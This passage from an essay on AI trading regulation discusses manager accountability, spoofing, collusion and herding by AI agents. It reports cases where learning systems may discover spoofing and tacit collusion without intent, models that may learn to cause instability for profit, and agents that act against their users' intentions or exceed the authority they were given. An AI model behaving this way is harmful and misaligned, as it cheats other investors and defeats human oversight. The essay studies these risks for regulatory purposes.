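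The proposal responds to what Buckley and colleagues call the black box problem. If an AI system causes harm that its users neither understood nor expected, a firm might argue that no person was to blame. Buckley and colleagues reply that a manager who is personally responsible for the system can't use ignorance of how it works as a defence, and so has a reason to find out before the firm relies on it. They doubt that outside supervision would be effective alone, and also want firms to carry out due diligence before using an AI system, require that people can explain its results, and set up committees to review it.

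The UK already has a regime of this kind. Regulators approve the senior managers of banks and other financial firms, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but only if they can show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Below the senior managers, the firm itself must certify that the people who approve trading algorithms, or who check that their use complies with the rules, are fit to do so.

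This test weakens the black box defence without eliminating it. A head of trading can't escape liability by saying that the algorithm made the decision. But one who had the algorithm tested, capped its positions and acted on every alert could argue that these were reasonable steps, even if the algorithm then did something nobody had foreseen. The alternative, holding managers liable however careful they were, would be harsh and would give them less reason to take care, since it would no longer protect them.

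Regulators rarely penalise individuals for technology failures. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. In the Citigroup case, the two UK regulators announced penalties only against the firm.

Loftus points out in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* that the regime makes it clear who is accountable, but less clear how that person can carry out the duty when an AI system gives different outputs in each interaction and works faster than any human team can oversee. The manager could become another of Elish's moral crumple zones. It is fairer to blame a senior manager than the Citigroup trader or a technician at Knight, because the manager can pay for better controls or refuse to use the algorithm. This holds only if the manager has that power. If a firm gives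 the title to someone without a budget or a veto, that person can be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

By 2026 financial authorities openly favoured this approach over human approval. In May, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). They were discussing AI in finance generally, but the incidents at Knight and Citigroup support their view for trading.

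The following month Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", and that finance may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. A Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, adds that regulators need a human to be responsible for the model. Seers (2026) describes the speech as a potential change of position for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

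Accountability can't replace the controls, however. Naming a responsible manager at Knight would not in itself have stopped any orders, but it might have led somebody to ask months earlier whether the 2-million-dollar limit was connected to anything.

### Manipulation without intent

Responsibility is harder to assign when an algorithm breaks the law in a way that nobody planned. Suppose a trader wants to sell 500 shares at 20 euros each. The trader first places large buy orders without intending to buy. Other traders take these as a sign of demand and raise their bids to 20.03 euros. The trader then sells the 500 shares at that price, gains an extra 15 euros, and cancels the buy orders. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal in the EU, the UK and the US.

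A trading system could learn the same trick. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward. If the reward is profit, and large orders that it later cancels happen to be followed by better prices, the system will place more of them. It can do this without any concept of deception, and its developers may never have thought of spoofing.

The legal and economic scholars Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argued in 2021 that trading systems that learn their own strategies could undermine the law on market abuse, which depends on traditional tests of liability such as intent and causation. American futures law defines spoofing as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, partly because his programmer testified that Coscia had asked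 for software that would act "like a decoy". If the software had learned the strategy by itself, there would have been no such request to use as evidence of intent.

Intent matters less under the EU's administrative rules, which prohibit orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore act on the effect of an order without proving what anyone intended. Criminal prosecution in the EU still generally requires intent. A firm can also breach Article 17 of MiFID II by failing to ensure that its systems cannot be used for market abuse. That duty covers a manager who let a profit-seeking system trade without testing it for manipulation, and it describes the manager's fault more accurately than a charge of manipulation would.

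Rules based on effects can prohibit legitimate trading. Market makers legitimately cancel most of their orders because they update their prices whenever the market moves. A regulator therefore needs to distinguish these cancellations from spoofing. If it can't ask what the trader intended, it can look for a pattern, such as a firm repeatedly cancelling large orders just after it trades on the other side.

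### Collusion without an agreement

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl also worried about algorithms that learn to collude. Suppose two algorithms correctly calculate that a share priced at 20 euros is worth 20.12, and every 250 shares they buy raise the price by one cent. If both buy 1,000 shares, the price rises to 20.08 and each gains 4 cents a share, or 40 euros. If both buy only 750, the price rises to 20.06 and each gains 45 euros. But if one buys 1,000 while the other buys 750, the price rises to 20.07, and the first gains 50 euros and the second 37.50. Each gains more by buying 1,000 whatever the other does, so both should end up buying 1,000 unless something sustains their restraint.

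The finance researchers Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in simulations, published in a 2025 working paper, that trading algorithms can learn this restraint in two ways without communicating. In a market with little random trading, an algorithm can detect from the price that its rival has bought more than usual, and it learns to respond by trading aggressively for a while. The prospect of this response restrains both algorithms. In a noisier market, an algorithm that trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck may wrongly learn that aggressive trading is never profitable. If all the algorithms learn this, they all trade cautiously and earn more. The researchers call the second mechanism "artificial stupidity".

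Other investors lose because prices reflect less of the information the algorithms have. In the example, the share trades at 20.06 instead of 20.08, so anyone who sells it gets a worse price. Competition law generally applies when firms have an agreement or some contact with each other, and here they have neither. The simulated markets were much simpler than real ones, which have many traders and changing conditions, so the results show that such collusion is possible but not how common it is.

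Firms can't easily prevent this kind of collusion through their own controls. Each algorithm appears to trade prudently, and a manager who examined its records would find no suspicious orders. An exchange or regulator can compare the behaviour of several firms, but would have to estimate how they would have traded if they had been competing. A named manager is therefore a weaker safeguard against collusion than against a malfunction like Knight's, which was visible in the firm's own positions.

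The Bank of England has given the risks of AI trading more attention over time. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, discussed them in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech on AI and financial stability (Hall, 2024). Global Trading's article of the same name reports his warnings that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if something went wrong. A committee report in 2025 went further and suggested that advanced trading models might learn to cause instability because they could profit from it, according to techyes' *Autonomous ai could crash trading markets*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's concern, in November 2026, that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

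### AI agents that trade

Agents built on language models don't yet seem to do much trading. Breeden cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. Adoption is likely to grow. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that financial firms increasingly intend to use advanced AI, and calls for more work on agents in payments and markets.

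Most of the evidence about how these agents would behave comes from simulations. In 2025 the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira built an artificial stock market in which language models traded with one another. The models followed their instructions, whether he told them to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The simulated market showed some features of real ones, including bubbles. Agents that reliably follow instructions are easier for a firm to control, but they can increase the risk to the market if many firms give similar instructions to similar models.

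Regulators use the term herding when many firms make the same trades at about the same time. Suppose 20 funds each hold 100 million euros of the same shares, and each tells its trading agent to sell half if the price falls 5 per cent. Such a fall would trigger orders to sell nearly a billion euros of shares at about the same time. Every agent would have done what its manager approved, and no single firm's controls would have detected a fault. Ordinary stop-loss rules can cause the same problem, but agents could make it worse if they are built on the same few models and interpret news in the same way.

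The Bank of England is testing for such behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, which it denied. Breeden described experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of giving agents objectives that reflect public policy as well as profit, and of using kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse.

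Agents also make the European approval rule harder to follow. RTS 6 requires a designated person to authorise a substantial update to an algorithm or a trading strategy. If an agent devises a new strategy every morning, and soon perhaps several an hour, that person would have to approve each one. The firm could instead have the person approve a range within which the agent may change its strategy, with fixed limits on what it can trade and how much it can lose. Those limits would then matter even more than they do now. RTS 6 dates from 2016 and has no specific rule for software that rewrites its own strategy, so approving a range is only a plausible way to apply it.

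According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that as AI agents became more common, firms could not keep validating models in the traditional way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. Participants also thought that agents challenged the whole idea of a human in the loop. If they are right, managers will often be unable to get the explanations that Buckley and colleagues wanted them to have, and will have to rely on testing what an agent does and restricting what it can do.

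The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, supports the same conclusion. It found that recent incidents had shown a growing risk of AI agents acting against their developers' and users' intentions as the agents take on more complex tasks with little human involvement. The committee called for strong controls on what agents can access, monitoring, and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It was considering AI throughout finance, but access is particularly important in trading because an agent that can send orders could cause losses like Knight's, in addition to the risk of misleading a trader with its research.

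Other regulators have so far said less about agents that trade. The FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* predicts that agents will support trading and liquidity management, and calls this a "profound step change" for markets. In June 2026 the FCA's Mills Review recommended that regulators monitor the growing autonomy of AI and adapt their rules, Banking Dive reports. ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) concentrates on the risk that frontier AI could severely disrupt market infrastructure, mainly through cyberattacks. But in the EU, a trader's approval doesn't stop trading from counting as algorithmic, so a firm can't avoid the controls by having someone approve what an agent proposes.

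In the United States, CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing rules apply when they use AI. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and take so many steps that their actions are hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to restrict what an agent can do. For a trading agent, a human could reasonably approve a new market, a higher loss limit or the release of a blocked order, which are rare enough for a person to think about.
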